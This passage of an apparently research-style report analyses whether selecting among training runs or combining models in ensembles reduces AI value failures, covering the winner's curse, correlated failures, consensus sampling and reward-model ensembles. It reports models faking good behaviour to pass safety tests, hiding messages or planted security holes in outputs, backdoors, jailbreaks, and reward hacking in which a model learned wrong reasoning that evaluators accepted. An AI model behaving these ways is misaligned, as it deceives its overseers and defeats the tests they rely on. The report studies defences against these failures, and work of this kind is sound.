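| Training on the test changes no model's values | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 1 |
| Training on the test aligns some models | 30% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 1 |
| Training on the test aligns many models | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 1 |

In the last row, the test has become useless, but the developer still has a better chance of getting an aligned model than selection would give, and needs only one training run.

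Such a gain might be possible early in training, when a model may be unable to fake good behaviour that a finished model could fake easily. If values also become harder to change as training goes on, an early push towards good behaviour could have a lasting effect, even if the same push at the end would only teach the model to pass. Ordinary post-training already works partly like this, since developers reward models for refusing harmful requests and hope that better values come with the habit. The developer could also select early, by discarding models that fail while they are still weak and continuing to train one that passes.

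Nobody has measured how much training on a particular test would change either number for a large model, so we don't know which side of this argument is right in general. A developer who can afford only one run has more reason to raise the share of aligned models, because it has no other model to choose if that one fails the test. Keeping a good test out of training makes more sense for a developer who can afford many runs.

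The critics also argue that spare runs are better used to find out which recipes are bad than to keep trying until a model passes. Suppose a developer has ten recipes, one of which always produces an aligned model while the other nine never do. If the developer picks recipes at random until a model passes, that model has the familiar 50 per cent chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains three models with each recipe, the good recipe has a 73 per cent chance of passing all three tests, and each bad one has a 0.1 per cent chance. A recipe that passes all three has about a 99 per cent chance of being the good one. This takes 30 runs, which may be feasible with small models, but it works only if the test's errors are random. If a bad recipe produces models that wrongly pass every time, repeating the test will not expose it.

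### When runs fail for the same reason

The 50 per cent figure assumes that each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success. That could be true if each attempt used a new recipe, drawn at random from a long and varied list. But runs of the same recipe share its data and objective, so they may all fail for the same reason. Even different recipes may share a flaw if the same people came up with them.

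Suppose a recipe has a 20 per cent chance of being promising, meaning that half of its runs are aligned, and an 80 per cent chance of being hopeless, meaning that none are. The first run still has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, or 50 per cent if it passes. But each failure makes it more likely that the recipe is hopeless, and therefore that the next model to pass is misaligned.

| Failures before the first pass | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
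|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 4 | 10% |

A developer who keeps trying new seeds until one passes ends up with an aligned model only 18 per cent of the time. If the recipe is hopeless, the developer keeps training until a misaligned model passes by luck. It is safer to decide in advance how many failures to accept before abandoning the recipe.

Selection therefore works only if the runs differ. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* makes this point about filtering models with interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. If all the models are alike, the filter may reject every one. The post predicts that fine-tuning large language models will produce enough variety, and cites the reward models chosen from 3 to 10 seeds as evidence. Those models were compared on skill at judging summaries, which may vary more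 or less than values do. The post also suggests that longer pretraining makes fine-tuned models more alike, but Kwok and colleagues later found that it sometimes made fine-tuning less stable.

### Why the best score is too good

A developer who keeps the model with the best score, instead of any model that passes, should expect that score to exaggerate how good the model is, an effect known as the *winner's curse*. Suppose 16 models all misbehave in exactly 10 per cent of situations, and the developer tests each on 100 prompts. By chance, the measured rates will have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the lowest will be about 5 per cent on average. The developer would then report about half the true rate for a model that is no better than the others.

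Testing several models against a pass mark causes the same problem. If a model passed when it misbehaved on at most 5 of the 100 prompts, each of these 16 would have about a 6 per cent chance of passing. The chance that at least one of them passed would be 61 per cent.

When the models really do differ, the winner is usually better than average, but by less than its score suggests. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the size of the effect for language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best. The same mathematics applies to choosing among training runs. If *s* is the standard deviation of the models' true scores, *e* is the standard deviation of the measurement error, and both follow normal curves, then

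*apparent lead of the winner over the average = κ × √(s² + e²)*

*true lead = κ × s² / √(s² + e²)*

Here κ depends only on the number of models, and is about 1.03 for 4 models and 1.77 for 16. Suppose the true rates of 16 models have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the measurement error is 3 points as before. The model with the best score will seem 6.4 points better than average but will really be only 2.0 points better. With 10,000 prompts per model, the error shrinks to 0.3 points, and the best-scoring model will seem 3.6 points better than average and really be 3.5 points better. A larger test therefore picks a better model and gives a more accurate score.

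Hu and Tang tested this with Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. At each step, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of questions that stayed the same throughout. With 16 questions, the final version's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 new questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Reusing the questions caused only part of the gap, since even when a new version won at the first step, the 16 questions overstated its improvement by 9.1 points on average.

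The remedy is to score the winner again on questions that weren't used to choose it. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh questions removed the average bias, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* similarly left the articles used to choose models out of its evaluations. In Hu and Tang's experiments, stricter rules for accepting a new version did not reliably improve the final results, so better measurement may be more useful than stricter rules.

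A test can also favour some runs because of where its questions came from. For each of their models, Chang and colleagues found the tenth of jailbreak prompts that worked best against it. They chose the prompts using half of the model's responses and measured its failure rate on the other half, so that prompts that had worked by luck would not inflate the rate. A model from another pretraining run on the same data failed on these prompts about 7 per cent less often than the first model. If a developer built a safety test from the first model's weaknesses, the second would look safer just because the test missed some of its own weaknesses. The developer should search each candidate for weaknesses separately, or write the test before looking at any of them.

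### Do lucky seeds stay lucky?

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* how much a developer can seem to gain by trying many seeds. They fine-tuned BERT-Large (340 million parameters) 2,100 times on four language tasks, changing only the seeds that set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the best of 625 runs scored 77.3 per cent. Earlier papers had reported 70.0 and 70.4 per cent for the same model.

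But Dodge and colleagues used the same 277 examples to choose the best model and to report its score. If equally good models are right 70 per cent of the time, Jordan's formula gives a standard deviation of 2.3 points between their scores on a test of this size. The best of 625 such models would score about 77 per cent by luck alone.

Luck was not the only cause, because some runs had gone wrong during training and scored about as well as a model that always gives the most common answer. Jordan's BERT runs, described earlier, used another of the four tasks and show how much of a lead carries over to new examples. For BERT-Base, the standard version, the 15 per cent of runs that scored highest on the validation set beat the average run by only 0.09 points on the test set, so choosing among runs was nearly pointless. For BERT-Large, runs that did well on the validation set tended to do well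 on the test set too.

Real differences between models accounted for about 86 per cent of the variance in BERT-Large's test scores, but only 7 per cent for BERT-Base. A BERT-Large run that beats the average by 2 points should therefore keep about 1.7 points of that lead on new examples, while a BERT-Base run should keep about 0.1. For this reason, Jordan supports trying many seeds for BERT-Large, the model that Dodge and colleagues used.

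Selection seems more useful for removing runs that have clearly gone wrong than for finding the best of the good ones. It may also help screen out value failures, if the failed runs form a group separate from the good ones and the test can detect them.

A property that accuracy hardly reflects can vary much more between seeds than accuracy does. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small image classifiers with different seeds to read handwritten digits. For each network, they checked how many of 100 images were certified, meaning that software could prove that no change to the image below a certain size would alter the network's answer. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At one size of change, the share of certified images averaged 54 per cent, with a standard deviation of 29 points.

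Test noise could explain at most about 5 of those 29 points, so the networks really differed. To test whether a seed that did well on some images would also do well on others, Le and Cao split the images into two halves and compared each network's results. For the digits, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.97 at every size of change. When they repeated the experiment with ten networks that detect frost in images of the surface of Mars, the correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, depending on the size of change.

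Le and Cao argue against choosing the seed with the most certified images. They say this amounts to tuning the seed on the test, and that a network whose robustness comes from a lucky seed has probably not learned the structure of its task. They add that the advantage may disappear on other images.

The first objection is valid when a researcher wants to show that one training method is better than another. It matters less when a developer needs one robust network, because a proof about a network holds no matter how the developer chose that network. But each proof covers only one image and small changes to it, so the developer would still need new images to estimate how robust the network is in general.

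The evidence that luck fails to carry over is also weak. With only ten networks, a measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.40 to 0.79. Each half also had only 50 images. A correlation of 0.31 between halves implies a reliability of 0.47 for all 100 images, by the formula Chang and colleagues used to correct for small samples. On average, a network would keep nearly half of its lead on a new set of 100 similar images.

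Jordan's results on unusual pictures suggest that it is harder to predict how a selected model will do on a new test set of a different kind. A developer who selects a model for refusing jailbreaks would have to test it separately for other behavior, such as cheating on programming tasks.

### What selection costs

Repeating the pretraining of a leading model is very expensive. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates by the research group Epoch AI up to July 2026, which put the most expensive training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the 2023 figure. If one run costs $300 million, the 5.6 runs in the first example would cost about $1.7 billion on average. Selection is much cheaper when failures are rare. With a tail rate of 1 per cent and a test that is right 90 per cent of the time, the developer would need a second run about one time in nine, and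 the average extra cost would be about $36 million.

Repeating the final training run once adds less than 50 per cent to a company's research computing if that run accounts for less than half of the total. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, explain that AI companies also use computing power for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. A second run could still delay the release by as long as the first run took, unless the company had enough hardware to train both models at once.

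Abandoning weak runs early can reduce the computing that selection requires. Dodge and colleagues looked for the best way to use the computing needed for 20 complete runs on their paraphrase task. The best strategy was to start 41 runs, pause them after 30 per cent of training and finish only the 11 most promising. This worked because early accuracy predicted final accuracy. To select for values this way, a developer would need an early sign that predicts the finished model's behaviour. Early tests can be misleading, as Li and colleagues found with their bracket networks.

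The cheapest option is usually to pretrain once and select among several post-training runs. Chang and colleagues' results for one-billion-parameter models can be used to estimate roughly how much this helps. A single model's failure rate on jailbreaks typically differs from its recipe's average by 3.44 points. Based on the shares of variance given earlier, post-training alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.1 points.

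| Candidates | Expected improvement of the best one over the average |
|---|---|
| 4 complete runs | 3.5 points |
| 4 post-training runs of one base model | 2.2 points |
| 16 post-training runs of one base model | 3.7 points |

These figures assume normal distributions and perfect measurement, and the shares of variance are uncertain. Still, they suggest that many post-training runs could lower the average failure rate as much as a few complete runs, probably for less money.

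Keeping the best of the 16 models would do much less to change *which* jailbreaks work, because models built on one base model fail on almost the same prompts. If a value failure comes from pretraining, every post-training run may have it. Trying more seeds then only gives a bad model more chances to pass the test. A test that catches 90 per cent of bad models has a 65 per cent chance of passing at least one bad model out of ten.

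Some post-training recipes also produce models so similar that choosing among them makes little difference to safety. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three ways of training an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model to refuse harmful requests. Choosing one seed over the other would have changed the share of harmful answers by at most 2.3 percentage points, though it would have changed the share of harmless requests refused by up to 8 points.

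The spread between runs depends on the training method. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three models by five methods, with three seeds each. The typical standard deviation of a value-agreement score between seeds was 0.012 for the most consistent combination of model and method and 0.076 for the least consistent. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning may add variation, which fits the wide spread in how often Feng and colleagues' models admitted failure. In a case like that, a developer could gain a lot by repeating only the reinforcement learning and keeping one of the more honest models.

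## Are several models used together safer than one?

A developer who has trained several models with one recipe can use them together, as an *ensemble*, instead of choosing one. Ensembles are often more accurate than single models because errors that only one member makes tend to cancel out. A value failure could cancel out too if only a few members have it, but not if the recipe gives it to most of them.

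### Four ways to combine runs

The simplest method is a vote, in which every model answers and the system returns the majority's answer. Suppose one of three models has a value failure and the other two are sound. On a yes-or-no question, the sound models outvote the bad one if they agree, but the bad model's answer determines the result if they disagree. This might happen fairly often, since two runs of the Llama model that Bui and colleagues fine-tuned disagreed on nearly one in ten items of a sentence test. Voting is also awkward for long answers, because two models rarely write the same text.

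Alternatively, the system could answer only when all the models agree. A single bad model then can't make the system give a harmful answer, but it can block a good one, so this rule is acceptable only where doing nothing is safe.

A third method averages the weights of several runs into one model, which takes no more compute to run than any single member. The sound runs dilute whatever a bad run learned rather than outvote it, and this might remove the bad behaviour or only make it rarer. *UMM-RM* (2025) mentions earlier work in which averaging the weights of reward models made their scores more reliable on unfamiliar inputs, but that result doesn't show what averaging does to a value failure in one run. Averaging also tends to fail when the runs lie in different basins. Juneja and colleagues found high barriers between BERTs that relied on different rules, so averaging a sound run with a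 bad one might also harm ordinary performance, which would at least alert the developer.

The fourth method uses an ensemble of reward models, rather than a single one, to score a language model's answers during training. A faulty reward model never answers users itself, but it can reinforce bad behavior in the language model. How much influence it has depends on how the developer combines the scores.

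### How often members fail together

If two runs each have a probability *p* of a value failure, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

*probability that both fail = p² + ρp(1 − p)*

The first term is the probability that both runs fail if they are independent, and the second is the extra risk from correlation. With a *p* of 5 per cent, both runs fail 0.25 per cent of the time if they are independent and about 2.6 per cent of the time if the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, if one run has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is more than half.

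Runs with separate seeds can have correlated failures because the recipe they share may have a flaw that makes them all fail. If a developer sees a 2.6 per cent chance of such a flaw, and expects 2.5 per cent of runs to fail at random if there is none, the correlation is about 0.5. A second run protects against the random failures but not against the flaw.

The formula does not extend to larger groups. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that the correlations between pairs of models cannot determine how often three or more fail together. For example, suppose three models each fail 5 per cent of the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. All three could fail together between 0.25 and 2.6 per cent of the time. At least two, enough to win a vote, could fail together between 2.6 and 7.4 per cent of the time, so a vote could be less safe than a single model.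 For three runs drawn at random from one recipe, the range for at least two failures is narrower, from 2.7 to 5.1 per cent.

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simple model of shared failure in which nine workers vote on a yes-or-no question. The workers err independently except when an occasional shared failure changes every worker's error rate at once. As an invented example, suppose a shared failure affects 5 per cent of questions and makes each worker wrong 90 per cent of the time, while on all other questions each worker is wrong 5 per cent of the time. A single worker is then wrong on 9.3 per cent of questions and the majority on 5.0 per cent. Voting removes almost all the independent errors but almost none of the shared ones, and adding more workers would not help.

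### Consensus sampling

In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) devised a way to require agreement among models even when no two would write the same text. They are concerned about harmful outputs that look harmless, such as a picture with a hidden message or code with a planted security hole. Their method compares how likely each model was to produce the output, rather than inspecting the output itself. For a language model, this likelihood is the product of the probabilities it assigns to successive tokens.

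The developer has *k* models and assumes that at least *s* of them are safe, without knowing which. The developer also chooses a maximum number of rounds, *R*. The method then works like this:

1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and have it write an answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the *k* models would have written exactly that answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest of these numbers divided by the average of all *k*.
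4. After a rejection, start again from step 1. After *R* rejections, give no answer.

For example, suppose a developer combines three models and assumes that two are safe. If the models would write a certain answer with probabilities of 4, 5 and 6 in a billion, the system accepts it 90 per cent of the time, which is the average of the two lowest probabilities (4.5) divided by the average of all three (5). If a bad model writes an answer containing a hidden message with a probability of 3,000 in a billion, and the other two would each write it with a probability of 1 in a billion, the system accepts it only about 0.1 per cent of the time.

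Step 1 produces any given answer with a probability equal to the average over all *k* models. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability in step 3 leaves the average of the *s* lowest probabilities. The chance of returning an unsafe answer in one round therefore cannot exceed the average risk of the *s* safest models, and over all the rounds

*risk of an unsafe answer ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models*

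If each safe model would give an unsafe answer one time in a million, ten rounds limit the risk to at most one in 100,000, whatever the other models do. The developer doesn't have to define "unsafe" in advance, because the limit holds for every possible set of outputs.

The drawback is that the system sometimes gives no answer. How often this happens depends on the *overlap* between the safe models. The overlap of two models is the sum, over every possible answer, of the lower of their two probabilities. Identical models have an overlap of 1, and models that never give the same answer have an overlap of 0. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the chance of no answer after *R* rounds is at most 0.9 to the power *R*. That is 35 per cent with ten rounds and 0.5 per cent with 50, but going from ten rounds to 50 also raises the limit on risk fivefold. The limit on the chance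 of no answer holds only if a majority of the models are safe.

Too little overlap between models is a serious practical problem. Overlap can shrink exponentially as answers get longer, and Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found little of it even between identically trained models. Several runs of one recipe may therefore rarely produce an answer that passes. Yes-or-no decisions and short factual answers are more promising. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest training the models to stay close to a common reference, such as a small model that developers trust not to hide anything.

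One test of consensus sampling used the image generator Janus-Pro-7B on 30 prompts. Two sources produced ordinary pictures, and a third hid a made-up 20-digit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never did. When allowed one round, it returned no picture for 37 per cent of prompts, but when allowed four it always returned one. With so few prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could still be as high as 12 per cent. The test was also easy, because both ordinary sources were the same model and so overlapped completely.

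*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that abstains less often. When the system has rejected every candidate, it flips a coin to choose between giving no answer and returning one of them. The original proof does not cover answers returned this way.

For value failures, the hardest assumption to justify is the number of safe models. If a developer trains three models from one recipe and assumes that two are safe, the guarantee no longer holds when two of them have the same failure. If 5 per cent of runs have a value failure, this happens at most 0.7 per cent of the time when the runs are independent, but it could happen several times as often if their failures have a correlation of 0.5. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against a backdoor planted in one model than against jailbreaks, since the same jailbreak often works on many models. The guarantee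 also limits the risk only for each prompt separately, so the total risk can grow over thousands of prompts.

### Several reward models

Researchers have studied ensembles of reward models as a defence against reward hacking. A language model trained with a single reward model can learn to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five reward models from one pretrained model, using the same data but different random seeds. The largest reward models in these groups had 1.3 billion parameters. A reward model with seven billion parameters stood in for human judges, so that the researchers could measure true quality cheaply. They compared three ways to combine the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. The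 invented scores below show how each method responds when one reward model is faulty.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Bad, but one model overrates it | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Good, but one model underrates it | 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, −3 | 0.8 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The mean ranks the bad answer above the first good one, while the two cautious rules do not. But under the cautious rules, one faulty model can drag down a good answer's score. If that model gave low scores to admissions of error, for instance, training with either rule would teach the language model to avoid admitting errors.

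Coste and colleagues first used the ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. Choosing from more answers never lowered the true quality of the chosen answer under the cautious rules, but it did under the mean when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced this loss of quality but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

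Later that year, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion using real human preferences. To test whether it matters which seed varies, the researchers pretrained T5, a language model, five times at each of three sizes, up to three billion parameters, and fine-tuned every copy five times as a reward model for each task. The 25 reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate on familiar data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time on two of the three tasks.

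Ensembles from different pretraining seeds helped more. In one test, three-billion-parameter reward models picked the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model then compared the chosen summary with one the language model wrote without this selection.

| What picked the summary | How often the picked summary won |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
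| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

Varying the pretraining seed did not always give a clear advantage. In a test of helpful dialogue, the advantage was not statistically significant when a separate judge model compared the picked answers, and the two kinds of ensemble differed little when the goal was factual accuracy. The pretraining seed also determined which part of the corpus each copy saw, so the five copies were not trained on exactly the same data.

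Even the more varied ensembles shared some faults. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, about half its answers were lists, compared with about 8 per cent in the human preference data. Summaries roughly doubled in length, and a model trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries that left out numbers. The individual reward models rewarded these habits, so combining their scores did not prevent them.

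Later work explains why. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives how quickly averaging reward models from different training runs reduces reward hacking. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse the errors that averaging leaves behind. In the simplest case, each judge's error is the sum of a part that all judges share and a part of its own. With *J* judges,

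*variance of the average error = variance of the shared part + (variance of one judge's own part) / J*

If the error shared by all judges and the error specific to each judge both have a variance of 1, the error variance is 2 for one judge, 1.2 for the average of five and 1.01 for the average of a hundred. Adding judges doesn't reduce the shared error, and a language model that searches for high scores can exploit it.

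Disagreement between the judges reveals only the errors they do not share. If every judge overrates confident answers by one point, the scores are the same as if confident answers really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that the developer cannot tell these two cases apart from the scores alone and so needs outside information about quality. By the same reasoning, agreement among several runs cannot rule out a value failure that all of them share.

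In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, rewarding it when evaluators judged its answers correct. With four different language models as evaluators, its accuracy first rose and then collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned styles of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted even when the answer was wrong. In a separate experiment with a single evaluator, showing the evaluator the correct answer to just 1 per cent of the problems prevented the collapse, which using four evaluators had not done. Such information is harder to obtain for values, where few questions have checkable answers.

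### Do models make the same mistakes?

The largest studies of shared errors compare different models, often from different companies, on factual questions. They give only indirect evidence about the values of identically trained models, but they show that models' errors can be far from independent.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. In one collection of multiple-choice results, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another collection, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

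Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Their measure corrects for how often two accurate models agree simply because both are right. If the trend applies to values too, ensembles may offer less protection as models improve. But models could make similar mistakes on hard exam questions because of the questions themselves, such as a tempting wrong option, rather than because they have similar priorities.

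One way to express the cost of correlated errors is to calculate how many independent judges would be as informative as the actual group:

*effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1) × average correlation)*

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models used as judges, so the nine were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

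Chen found that even this kind of calculation can be too optimistic about the worst cases. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted about 2 per cent. Voting cannot solve these problems, because it can only select an answer that at least one model gave. Among groups of similar quality, however, Chen found that those whose members made more varied errors did better.

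The harm from shared errors is clearer in medicine. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested four groups of three models on 200 radiology questions. On average, a majority vote was no better than the best member of its group. All three models chose the same wrong option on 5.9 per cent of questions when they answered from memory, and on 6.5 per cent when they could consult retrieved articles. With retrieved articles, one group of large models got 13 per cent of questions wrong by majority vote, and all three models agreed on the wrong answer to 9 per cent of questions. Requiring all three to agree before answering would have prevented less than a third of that group's errors.

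In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of 305 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote provided no way to identify which one.

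The vote still beat the average of the 15 models, which was about 75 per cent, by almost ten points. It lost to the best model partly because much weaker ones had equal votes. A developer who trains several models with the same recipe usually doesn't know which has the best values, so the average model is a fairer comparison than the best one.

### Runs of the same recipe

Runs of the same recipe share their training data, which should make their errors more alike than those of models from different companies. Changing only the seed is therefore a weak way to create variety. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten language models used as judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. An ensemble helps most when a value failure affects only an occasional run by chance, because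 the other runs will usually lack it and could outvote or block the bad one.

No study found for this report directly tests whether an ensemble of runs from one recipe has fewer value failures than a single run. The closest is *CoinRun* (2023), which describes an attempt to solve goal misgeneralization in the coin game. Its approach belongs to a family of methods that train multiple models and then choose the most suitable one, which is closer to selection than to using the models together.

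In Chang and colleagues' results on refusal, a jailbreak that almost always worked on one model also almost always worked on a model from another pretraining run in 61 per cent of cases. As a rough guide, this suggests that a system that answered only when both models were willing would stop some of the jailbreaks that reliably work on one of them, but most would still usually work.
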